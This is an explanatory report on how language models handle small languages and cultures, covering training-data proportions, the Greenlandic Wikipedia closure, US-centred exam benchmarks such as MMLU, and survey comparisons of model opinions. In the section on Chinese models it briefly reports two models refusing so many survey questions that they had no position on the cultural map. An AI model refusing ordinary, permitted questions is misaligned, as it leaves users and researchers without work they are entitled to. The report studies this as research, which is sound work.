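Stricter filtering has a drawback for small languages. According to the Hugging Face page for *MADLAD-400*, an audited dataset of 419 languages, heavier filtering may leave out text some users need. The dataset therefore comes in a cleaned version and a noisy one.

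### How much of each language to use

The finished FineWeb2 has 1,868 datasets, each for one language in one script. Only 203 hold at least 10,000 documents, and 642 hold 100 or fewer.

A developer who trains one model on many languages then has to choose the proportions. If the developer used all the text, small languages would make up almost none of the training data, so a common rule is to sample each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to a power below 1, often 0.3. In CC-100, English has about 1,300 times as much data as Hausa. Under the rule, the model trains on only about nine times as much English as Hausa (1,344^0.3 ≈ 8.7), but it also trains on each Hausa page about 155 times as often as each English one. The repetition adds no new vocabulary or facts, and it repeats any errors too. If much of the Hausa folder were mislabelled English, the extra weight would go to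 English.

### Wikipedia as a source and as a standard

In 70% of FineWeb2's datasets, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Often little else exists online in those languages. But language identifiers also learn many small languages from Bible text, so they are better at recognising similar text. Because their training examples lack variety, they in effect treat Bible-like text as the standard for the language.

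Wikipedia also helps set FineWeb2's filters. Documents must contain at least two words from a list of the language's most common ones, and Wikipedia was among the sources for those lists. For some languages, it contained so much English that many of the "common words" were English, and the researchers had to correct this. A poor-quality small Wikipedia can therefore do harm both as training text and as a standard for judging other pages.

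The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia became the best-known example. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that non-speakers had filled much of the edition with machine-translated articles containing grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who did not speak it.

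On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikipedia's language committee announced that the Greenlandic edition would close. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a repost of the decision, says that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and a single active administrator had been deleting machine-made text. The committee member cited the risk of harm to the language and recommended moving any remaining content to an incubator site for possible future use.

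Closing the site does not remove its pages from datasets that already hold them. FineWeb2's most recent crawl dates from April 2024, well before the decision. A model trained on such pages learns to predict the translator's mistakes, and nothing in a pretraining dataset marks them as different from a fluent speaker's sentences. If people then use the model to write new articles, the next crawl may collect the model's mistakes too.

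How much damage this has done to current models is less clear. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist in Norway, found it hard to imagine that bad Wikipedias would have no consequences for AI, but he was stating an expectation rather than a measurement. A source quoted by Polar Journal says that models like ChatGPT have suddenly become able to produce high-quality translations of Greenlandic texts. This is one person's judgement, and a model that understands Greenlandic well may not write it well. Still, it suggests that a poor Wikipedia need not limit a model permanently.

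### How far the gap has closed

Counting web pages may exaggerate the problem, because models transfer skills between languages. A model that has learned arithmetic from English text needs only enough Amharic to understand the question and phrase an answer. FineWeb2's experiments cannot measure how much this helps, because they used a separate model for each language.

*The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, an April 2024 article in The Atlantic, reports that a popular model described Fon as "a fictional language", though millions of people speak it in and around Benin. Models have improved, however, and the same article quotes the machine-translation researcher Alexandra Birch on the "enormous progress" in modelling low-resource languages.

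The World Bank says in an August 2026 analysis that models often lack accuracy and nuance where they could matter most, but it infers this from the shortage of text and does not test any models. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), the longer World Bank article behind the analysis, cites a 2024 paper for the claim. Although the evidence about web pages is current, the evidence about models is two years old, which is a long time in this field.

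Ortiz Suarez and colleagues more recently measured a narrow skill, naming the language of a piece of text. They compared OpenAI's models with GlotLID, again using F1 scores.

| System | 76 widely supported languages | African languages | 1,351 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 89.0 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 91.8 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| GlotLID | 93.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the gap between the widely supported languages and the African ones shrank from about 32 points to 25. This is progress, though the gap shrank partly because the widely supported languages had little room left to improve. Their scores closed about a quarter of the remaining distance to 100, while the African languages' scores closed about a fifth.

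GlotLID's measured lead on rare languages is probably too large, because much of the test text in those languages comes from the Bible, as does most of the text GlotLID learned them from. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, which may do better. A model that fails to identify a language can still answer questions in it, and a model can write badly in a language it identifies correctly. Exam questions translated into many languages test more useful skills, but they have their own problems.

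For the languages with the least text, nobody can yet meaningfully score even language identification. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that many of these languages have no separate test text, because the little text that exists, usually scripture, was already used to train the identifiers.

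## Exam benchmarks written from a US point of view

Developers usually test what a language model knows with an exam, and for years the standard one has been MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a test of "extensive world knowledge". Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, and for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Some of the high school questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, which American teenagers take for college credit.

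Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) still calls MMLU a standard benchmark and analyses answers from 4,272 models.

### Two questions about numbers

In one of the elementary mathematics questions, 30 people will play basketball in teams of five, and the test taker has to say how to find the number of teams. The answer, to divide 30 by 5, is the same everywhere.

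A professional accounting question concerns Krete, an unmarried employee. Her employer withheld $16,000 in federal income tax, her tax for the year came to $16,500, and she paid the rest by the end of April. Test-takers must work out how much is subject to the penalty for underpaying estimated tax. The answer is $0, because US rules waive this penalty if the shortfall after withholding is under $1,000. The options also include $500, the difference between her tax and the amount withheld. An accountant in Nigeria who knows Nigerian tax law perfectly could easily get this wrong, even if the question were translated into Yoruba.

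Other questions are less obviously tied to the US. One, from the subject Moral Scenarios, asks whether it is clearly wrong to drive very fast on a racetrack, and whether it is clearly wrong in the suburbs. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the instructions for this subject refer to "moral standards in the US". Someone who sees only a model's average score for general knowledge cannot tell that it depends partly on those standards.

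### How much of the test depends on culture

Singh and colleagues had 200 people review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three reviewers read each question and tagged it if answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers applied the same tag. By this standard, 792 questions (28%) counted as culturally sensitive and the other 2,058 as neutral.

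| Field | Questions reviewed | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 (68%) |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 (35%) |
| Business | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 (5%) |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 (2%) |
| Other | 100 | 64 (64%) |

Of the questions that required knowledge of a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The North American questions made up about one in eight of all the questions reviewed. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and nearly three quarters of those were about the United States. Another 1.1%, or about four questions in the whole sample, concerned African culture.

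The 28% is probably too low for the full test, because the sample of 2,850 questions takes 50 from every subject. In the data used by *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, MMLU's subjects range from 91 to 1,534 questions, and the largest is almost certainly professional law. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a test based on MMLU in Latvian and Giriama (a language of coastal Kenya), has 57 questions on professional law, nine on US history and three on abstract algebra. A proportional sample of the same size would have had about 310 questions from the largest subject instead of 50.

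The reviewers' guidelines are also debatable. They count logical fallacies and philosophical concepts as cultural knowledge, although universities worldwide teach both, and they count a Creative Commons licence as specific to a region, although people in many countries use them. But every question reviewed in Clinical Knowledge counted as neutral. Hendrycks and colleagues print a question from that subject that asks how many times to try inserting a cannula before handing the job to a senior colleague. The answer depends on a hospital's customs, and many rural clinics have no senior colleague to call. Different guidelines could easily move the total by several points, though they would hardly change which country dominates.

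### When two models swap places

Suppose model A answers 70% of the neutral questions correctly and 60% of the culturally sensitive ones, while model B gets 66% and 68%. Their overall scores on the 2,850 questions are:

A: (2,058 × 70% + 792 × 60%) ÷ 2,850 = 67.2%

B: (2,058 × 66% + 792 × 68%) ÷ 2,850 = 66.6%

Model A comes first overall, but Model B is eight points ahead on the culturally sensitive questions. Most of those questions are about the United States and Europe, so B's lead is not evidence that it would suit users in Ghana better, and the scores don't measure whether either model knows any Ghanaian history. For a Ghanaian school, A's four-point lead on the neutral questions is probably more relevant, but the overall score reduces that lead to less than a point.

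Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in 42 languages on all the reviewed questions, then separately on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive ones. Compared with the overall ranking, the neutral questions led to an average of 3.4 changes of rank per language, adding up to 3.7 places. The sensitive questions led to 5.7 changes, adding up to 7.3 places. In German and Spanish, for example, Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5 7B rose one place on the neutral questions and fell three on the sensitive ones. Google's Gemma 2 9B kept its place on the neutral questions and rose two on the sensitive ones.

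Culture may explain only part of this. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. Even a random set of 792 questions would probably have changed the order more than the other 2,058 did. The two sets also differ in subject, with humanities and social sciences supplying 82% of the sensitive questions, and science, technology and mathematics supplying 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in history will therefore rank lower on the sensitive questions, whichever country's history they cover.

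A smaller version of the test has 200 questions of each kind per language, so the two sets are the same size. The paper says that rankings were still less stable on the sensitive questions, especially in low-resource languages. Its results include exceptions such as German, where models moved four places in total on the neutral questions and two on the sensitive ones. The paper's evidence that MMLU is full of American material is much stronger than its evidence that this material changes which model scores highest. The largest open models moved less than the mid-sized ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and rankings of today's much stronger models may be steadier.

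### The skew in other popular tests

Other benchmarks share MMLU's US point of view. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers behind 30 widely used tests and analysed the questions in 20 of them. They matched the people, places and events in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and looked up details such as location, gender and religion.

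Most locations named in the tests were in North America and Western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the named locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, which tests reasoning in several steps, the shares were 31% and 15%, followed by Brazil and Japan with 4% each. Men outnumbered women in all the tests based on Wikipedia. One of these, a reading test called DROP, has questions about history articles and summaries of American football games.

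Kraft and colleagues also report that Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of 15 tests. This is weaker evidence, because Christianity is the world's largest religion and would rank near the top in a representative test too. Using Wikidata may also exaggerate the overall skew, since the software cannot match a person or village that has no entry there. The software found fewer than 100 matches in MMLU, mostly anatomical terms, so the study provides little evidence about MMLU's geographic skew.

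The people who made these tests were concentrated in a few places. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers, and researchers at the University of Washington, in the same city, co-wrote eight. For 17 of the 29 tests that used human annotators, the papers gave no information about who the annotators were. Where a paper did name the annotators' country or region, it was always the United States, Canada or North America. All but one of the tests were only in English, and fewer than half of the papers mentioned the test's language. No paper gave better representation of the world's people as a reason for making a new test.

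American authors may have produced American questions, but Kraft and colleagues could not test this because the papers give too little information about who did the work. Other causes are likely too. For example, BoolQ's questions come from Google searches, so they partly reflect who searches Google in English.

### From a translated test to a claim about languages

Developers have often tested models in other languages by translating MMLU. In 2023, researchers used ChatGPT to translate it into 26 languages. OpenAI later paid professional translators to produce a version in 14 languages, called MMMLU, and Singh and colleagues combined human and machine translation to cover 42, including English. Translation does not change what the questions are about, so a question about tax owed to the US government is still about US tax in all 42 languages.

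Machine-translated test questions can also make a model look better than it is. When Singh and colleagues tested models in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated questions than on those translated by people. The researchers suspect that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so the machine-translated questions, though stilted, were closer to their training data. A person writing ordinary Yoruba to a chatbot would then get worse answers than one would expect from the test score. The same could happen with any language whose web text is mostly machine-translated.

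Developers were still reporting MMMLU scores for new models in 2026, sometimes as a single average over all the languages. An average can hide a failure in one language, since a model that scores 90% in 13 languages and guesses at random in the fourteenth still averages 85%.

Developers then summarize the scores in release documents. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) claims "significant improvement on text in non-English languages". In July 2026, Anthropic listed multilingual work among the areas in which it had tested Claude Opus 5, and called the model "substantially stronger" than its predecessor "across the board". Both statements may well be true, but neither names a language. A reader might take them as evidence that the model can explain a Kenyan land law in Swahili, although a translated American exam would not have tested knowledge of Kenyan law.

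### Tests written locally

An alternative is to use questions from the places where people will use the model. Researchers have built such tests from exams in many countries, including China, Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam. Most of these tests cover one language. Singh and colleagues call INCLUDE (2024) one of the most extensive because it combines local exams from various countries in 44 languages. BLEnD (2024) instead tests everyday knowledge, such as what people eat and how they celebrate holidays. OpenAI's IndQA (2025) has questions about Indian culture and daily life that specialists in India wrote in Indian languages.

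A test in a local language doesn't necessarily test local knowledge. AfriMMLU covers a range of African languages, but its questions are translated from MMLU. It is useful for testing how well a model handles Hausa or Zulu, but it can't show whether the model can answer questions about Nigeria or South Africa.

One advantage of translated tests is that they let developers compare a model's performance across languages. Because the questions are the same, a lower score in Hausa than in French means the model does worse in Hausa, provided both translations are good. Scores from local exams do not allow this comparison. If a model gets 80% on Korean exams and 65% on Turkish ones, it may have less knowledge of Turkey, or the Turkish exams may be harder. Developers need translated tests to measure how well a model's abilities carry over into a language, and local exams to measure its knowledge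 of a place.

Local tests can also favour one group's view of India or Nigeria over another's. Exam boards base their questions on an official curriculum, which may give the government's account of a civil war or leave out a minority's. Exams also favour the languages schools teach in. The problem is even clearer with questions about everyday life. A wedding meal in Kano is different from one in Enugu, and if test makers ask five Nigerians and keep the majority's answer, a smaller group's answer will usually be lost, as it is when labellers vote on offensive comments.

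This is a good reason to design local tests carefully, but it doesn't justify staying with MMLU, where only about four of the 2,850 reviewed questions required knowledge of African culture. Test makers can accept several answers, record which region each came from, and leave out questions on which local people seriously disagree. They could also label a contested answer as the position of a particular exam board. These choices would still exclude some people, but people in Nigeria could see and dispute them.

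### Whether an old exam still matters

The review supports the argument that most of MMLU has nothing to do with culture. Only 23 of the 950 questions in science, technology and mathematics counted as culturally sensitive, so a developer who wants to know whether a model can do algebra in Bengali can reasonably use a translated MMLU. This works best if the developer reports results on the neutral questions separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend. That takes little extra work because they have published their labels.

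The other defence of MMLU, that it is nearly obsolete, is largely right for rankings at the top. The best models have learned most of what it asks, including the American law, so its American questions no longer do much to separate them. But a score becomes more misleading as it approaches 100%, because it looks like proof that a model knows nearly everything worth asking. A model could answer every MMLU question correctly and still know almost nothing about the history of Mali. Smaller models, which people can run cheaply on their own machines, are also further from a perfect score, so the choice of questions still affects their ranking.

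### The argument of *The Benchmark Trap*

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that such tests measure models badly and also influence which data laboratories collect. In their account, winning on a popular benchmark brings a laboratory prestige, citations and trust, so developers build models that will do well on it. If a test has few questions about Africa or South Asia, data about those regions will not raise the score, and a laboratory has less reason to pay for collecting and cleaning it, which is expensive. The next models then do worse on questions about these regions, and the test does not detect it.

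They call one part of this process the "naturalisation" of ground truths, a form of reification in which a benchmark becomes the standard that everyone uses. Their example outside geography is Perspective API, which scores how toxic comments are. Many researchers adopted its scores as the accepted measure despite its known biases.

Branford and Kraft describe the harm in terms taken from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who distinguished five "faces" of oppression. They find four of them in AI testing:

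- Exploitation, because researchers everywhere work to improve scores while a few rich companies collect most of the benefit.
- Marginalisation, because work on low-resource languages earns little recognition.
- Powerlessness, because users and most researchers must accept standards that they had no part in setting.
- Cultural imperialism, because one group's knowledge passes for everyone's.

They do not accuse most researchers of bad intentions. Using the benchmark everyone else uses is a defensible choice for each laboratory, but the harm comes from all of them making it. They call the injustice "avoidable" because the largest companies could change the system and have not.

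The MMLU review provides a rough check on Branford and Kraft's claim about incentives. About 80 of the 2,850 questions required knowledge of a region outside North America and Europe. A model that went from knowing nothing about all those regions to knowing everything would gain less than three percentage points on the sample. The same improvement for North America would add about 12, although far fewer people live there. On this test, at least, the incentive is real and quite large.

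It is harder to say whether the benchmarks' US point of view has shaped the models. *The Benchmark Trap* has no new data, and its evidence of geographical skew rests largely on an earlier study that Kraft co-wrote, which examined the tests and not the models trained to pass them. Companies also have reasons to improve their models that don't come from popular benchmarks, such as customers in India. OpenAI paid for human translations into Yoruba and Swahili and commissioned IndQA. Its models also became better at recognising African languages between GPT-4o and GPT-5, a skill that MMLU does not test. A stronger test of the theory would track models after a local benchmark becomes popular. If they then improve faster on questions about that country than on similar questions about its neighbours, the benchmark is probably the cause.

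Branford and Kraft also overstate their case when they write that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing but mislead the public and exclude outsiders. MMLU was useful in 2020 because it showed that GPT-3 was far better than smaller models, which were close to guessing, and that even GPT-3 was poor at calculation. The problem was treating an exam assembled largely from American sources as a measure of knowledge in general.

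They recommend local evaluation, repeated over time and tied to a specific use, with the people affected helping to decide what counts as a good answer. This would suit a hospital in Nairobi choosing a model for its nurses much better than any general exam. But it would be expensive, and a small hospital cannot run its own research programme. A cheaper first step would be for companies that publish an average over 14 languages to also publish the 14 separate scores, which they have already calculated.

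## Whose opinions a language model gives as the human average

Some questions have no correct answer, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, but a chatbot will usually pick an answer if someone asks it to. To find out whose views these answers resemble, researchers ask language models questions from international opinion polls and compare the models' answers with those people gave in each country.

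Researchers most often compare models' answers with the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), 93,728 people in 64 countries answered the survey's latest wave between 2017 and 2022. Researchers treat each country's answers as the ground truth for that country.

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that a model's answers are closer to those of some countries than others, which researchers can show by comparing answers. The second is that the model misreports what people elsewhere think. To show this, researchers have to ask the model how those people would answer and check its reply against a poll. The third is that a model should match opinion in the place where people use it, which polls can't settle.

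### Scoring one question

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compare the model's probability for each option with the share of people who chose it:

similarity = 1 − √(H(m) − (H(p) + H(q)) ÷ 2)

Here p is the model's set of percentages, q is the country's, and m is the average of the two. H, the sum of −x × log₂(x) over each option's share x, measures how evenly a set of percentages is spread. It is 0 if everyone picks the same option and 1 for an even split between two. The final score ranges from 0 for answers with no overlap to 1 for identical answers.

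Suppose a language model and people in two countries are asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gives democracy 90%, while 60% of people in country A and 20% in country B choose it.

Country A: 1 − √(0.811 − (0.469 + 0.971) ÷ 2) = 0.70

Country B: 1 − √(0.993 − (0.469 + 0.722) ÷ 2) = 0.37

The model is closer to country A. Researchers repeat this for every question and take the average. But a model that split its answer 50–50 would score 0.91 for country A and 0.73 for country B, so an even split alone would make it seem closer to both countries. The order of the countries is therefore more informative than the scores.

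### Near the United States, far from Ethiopia

Durmus and colleagues asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Of these three groups, the Americans were closest to the model, but they were still about 40 points away.

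*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) sampled 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each World Values Survey question and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In the 49 nations with the necessary data, the match weakened as cultural distance from the United States grew (a correlation of −0.70). The match correlated even more strongly with income per person (0.85), so GPT's apparent closeness to Western countries may partly reflect their wealth.

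Atari and colleagues also asked GPT 1,100 times to list ways an "average person" might complete a sentence starting "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, as people in Western countries tend to do. People elsewhere more often describe themselves by their family and social roles. This is closer to reification than the survey answers are, because GPT was describing people in general but described them the way a minority see themselves.

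*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five GPT models on a well-known map of 107 countries and territories. Answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (personal freedom and tolerance). When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

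### Newer models, including Chinese ones

In July 2026, The Economist put the survey's questions to 25 leading models. According to extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most of them fell in the same quarter of the map as the Western liberal democracies, and were generally even more secular and more inclined to self-expression. Elon Musk's Grok was an exception and gave more traditional answers than nearly every country. Calling the models' lean "American" is therefore imprecise, because many of them lean further in that direction than Americans do.

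Models from China can answer differently from people in China. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao's test with 12 models, including three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model, Yi. Two of the 12 refused so many questions that they had no position on the map. The other ten, including all four Chinese models, landed on the self-expression side.

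Results from other questionnaires are less consistent. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used Hofstede's dimensions, a set of national scores for traits such as acceptance of unequal power. Qwen's results closely matched China's, while DeepSeek's were closer to those of US models on some dimensions. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's survey matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. A company's home country is evidently a poor predictor of its model's answers, and the country a model matches best can change with the questionnaire.

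A model's answers also depend on the language of the question. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Even so, answers in Chinese may not match what Chinese people think. The Economist describes a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues that asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. The text available in a language is not a random sample of its speakers' opinions, and in some countries the state heavily influences that text.

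### Predicting what other people think

A model's answers can be close to those of Finns by default but further away when it is asked to answer as a Finn. Tao and colleagues ran their test again, this time telling the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Naming the country brought the answers closer for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and for up to 81% with the other recent models. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which still leaves a good deal of error.

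A language model may answer differently when it plays a Jordanian than when it predicts what a Jordanian would say. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of country and language, such as Kenya in English and Jordan in Arabic. The table shows the average gap between a model's answer and the local responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

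| Model | Own answer, in English | Playing a person from the country | Predicting that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models. Asking in the local language without naming a country moved Gemini's answers slightly closer to those of the language's speakers, and the other three models' answers slightly further away. Naming the country helped most on questions about religion, gender roles and work, and least on questions about democracy and trust in institutions.

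Part of the remaining gap would exist even if the models made no errors, because each model gave one answer per question and one answer cannot match a divided population. If 60% of Kenyans say yes and 40% say no, the best possible answer, "yes", still leaves a gap of 0.4. The table is good evidence that prediction works better than role-play, but it doesn't measure how badly the models misreport local opinion.

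Durmus and colleagues give the clearest example of misreporting, because they recorded the model's full set of probabilities. They asked the model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. It put the chance of "morally unacceptable" at 74%, while about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, the same share as in the United States. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Models can also understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the survey values.

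### The people who rate the answers

The skew probably begins in pretraining. The Economist's test included Talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described the model as "very proud" to be British.

After pretraining, developers usually adjust a chatbot with human ratings. People see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that this second model scores highly. The raters' preferences become the standard for a good answer, even on questions where people disagree.

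OpenAI described this method in 2022. It had employed about 40 contractors and wrote, in a passage Högberg and colleagues quote, that they were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use its models. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was trained on ratings that came mainly from North Americans.

There is little evidence that such raters make a model more American. Durmus and colleagues compared different amounts of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have made GPT-3.5 more secular than GPT-3, but say they can only speculate about the later models because OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained them.

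One remedy is to recruit a wider range of raters. For PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), a demographically balanced group of people rated answers from 21 models in conversations about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that a wider range of raters was not enough. In their example, someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every answer on offer is secular, a religious rater can only choose the least unsuitable, and the developer never learns what that person wanted.

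The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests: three written to represent different values and one ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. Their preferences varied widely within every country, including the United States, and centred on the balanced answers. In English, all 21 models the researchers tested wrote almost entirely secular, self-expressive answers. Only 41% of participants' preferences fell within the range the models covered.

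That figure may be somewhat too low. It excludes cases where a participant preferred Llama's ordinary answer, and GPT-4o, which was used to judge the models' answers, matched the researchers' own labels only 80–91% of the time. Still, the spread among Americans makes it hard to attribute the models' uniformity to American raters alone.

The team got more varied answers by telling one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" instead of drawing four separate answers. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. Four standard methods of adjusting a model had done poorly at teaching it any of these preferences from PRISM's answers, but they did much better with the varied ones. Meta then used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319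 comparisons by people in the same five countries. None is in Africa, and India is the only one in Asia.

### How much of the result is noise

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey results may reveal more about the survey's format than about the model. They gave five leading models 180 questions for which they had answers from people in 15 countries, and changed only the presentation. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the model replied with either a number or the words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

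In another test, researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries. It showed clear preferences when all four options favoured one country or the other, but when the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With the better of two prompts, the models' answers were still 1.94 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. They conclude that people from different countries are better stand-ins for one another than a model is. This comparison seems unfair to the models, because a country's figure averages over many people, which pulls countries towards one another, while a model gives something closer to one person's answers. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and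 Schapiro, 2026) reports that only about 5–7% of the variation in attitudes to AI across 29 countries lay between countries, with the rest among people in the same country. If other opinions vary in the same way, a typical Nigerian may well be further from the Nigerian average than the German average is.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise in the cultural map itself. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, more than half of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan. They also calculated a ratio for each model and question:

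noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1, meaning more noise than signal, in 49 of 117 cases (42%). The signal here is how much the models differ from one another. Suppose every model rates the acceptability of abortion between 8 and 9 out of 10, and rewording the question moves each rating by a point. The ratio would be above 1, but every model's rating would still be far from the average in a country where people average 2. The 42% is therefore a good reason not to rank models by their culture, but it doesn't undermine the finding that they lean the same way as a group.

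The best argument against noise is that random errors should scatter the models in all directions, but the models lean towards self-expression. This lean remained when Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for four of their five models. A faulty questionnaire, however, could push every model the same way. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models further towards self-expression on average. But Zhang and colleagues found the same lean in ordinary written replies without set options, so the survey format cannot be the whole explanation.

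*The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries in the internal calculations of three models with the distances between them in the World Values Survey. The correlations were 0.28 for Google's Gemma, 0.34 for Meta's Llama and 0.52 for Qwen, while geographical distance alone gave 0.25. The models therefore hold some information about which countries resemble each other, though only Qwen clearly did better than geographical distance. This is evidence about whether a model can describe other countries' values, not about whose values its own answers follow.

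Khan and colleagues write that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. The lean of models as a group is well supported, but a claim that one model is "closest to Finland" needs testing with several wordings, several formats and a neutral option before anyone should rely on it.

### Whether a model should match local opinion

None of this shows that a chatbot in Jordan should answer as Jordanians do. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes that regulators compare AI systems' answers with national survey samples. That would show a government how far a model's answers differ from those of its citizens, but someone would still have to decide whether the difference is a fault.

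One Pew question is whether men make better business executives than women. If most people in a country agree, a model that matched them would tell a woman there that she is less suited to the job. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia therefore checked five models' answers against human rights principles as well as the values of Western countries. The opposite worry is that a few mostly American companies decide what counts as reasonable for everyone else. Both worries seem justified. Matching the national average would not resolve them, because it would replace one majority's view with another's and still leave out dissenters.

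Whose opinions a model should give depends partly on the task. A student who asks what Jordanians think about divorce needs an accurate report, whatever the model's developers believe. Someone who asks for help with a letter to an uncle wants the letter to express their own values, and Tao and colleagues worry that a model's bias could misrepresent people in this kind of writing. When someone asks what is right, a model can set out the main positions, though choosing which ones to include is also a judgement.

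### Simulated survey respondents

The skew matters most when a model's answers replace people's. Some researchers and companies now describe a person to a model, such as a 45-year-old woman with a certain education, income and religion, and ask how she would answer a survey. They repeat this for hundreds of invented or real profiles, which is much cheaper than interviewing people. Nguyen and Ahmad trace the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns of answers from an American election survey.

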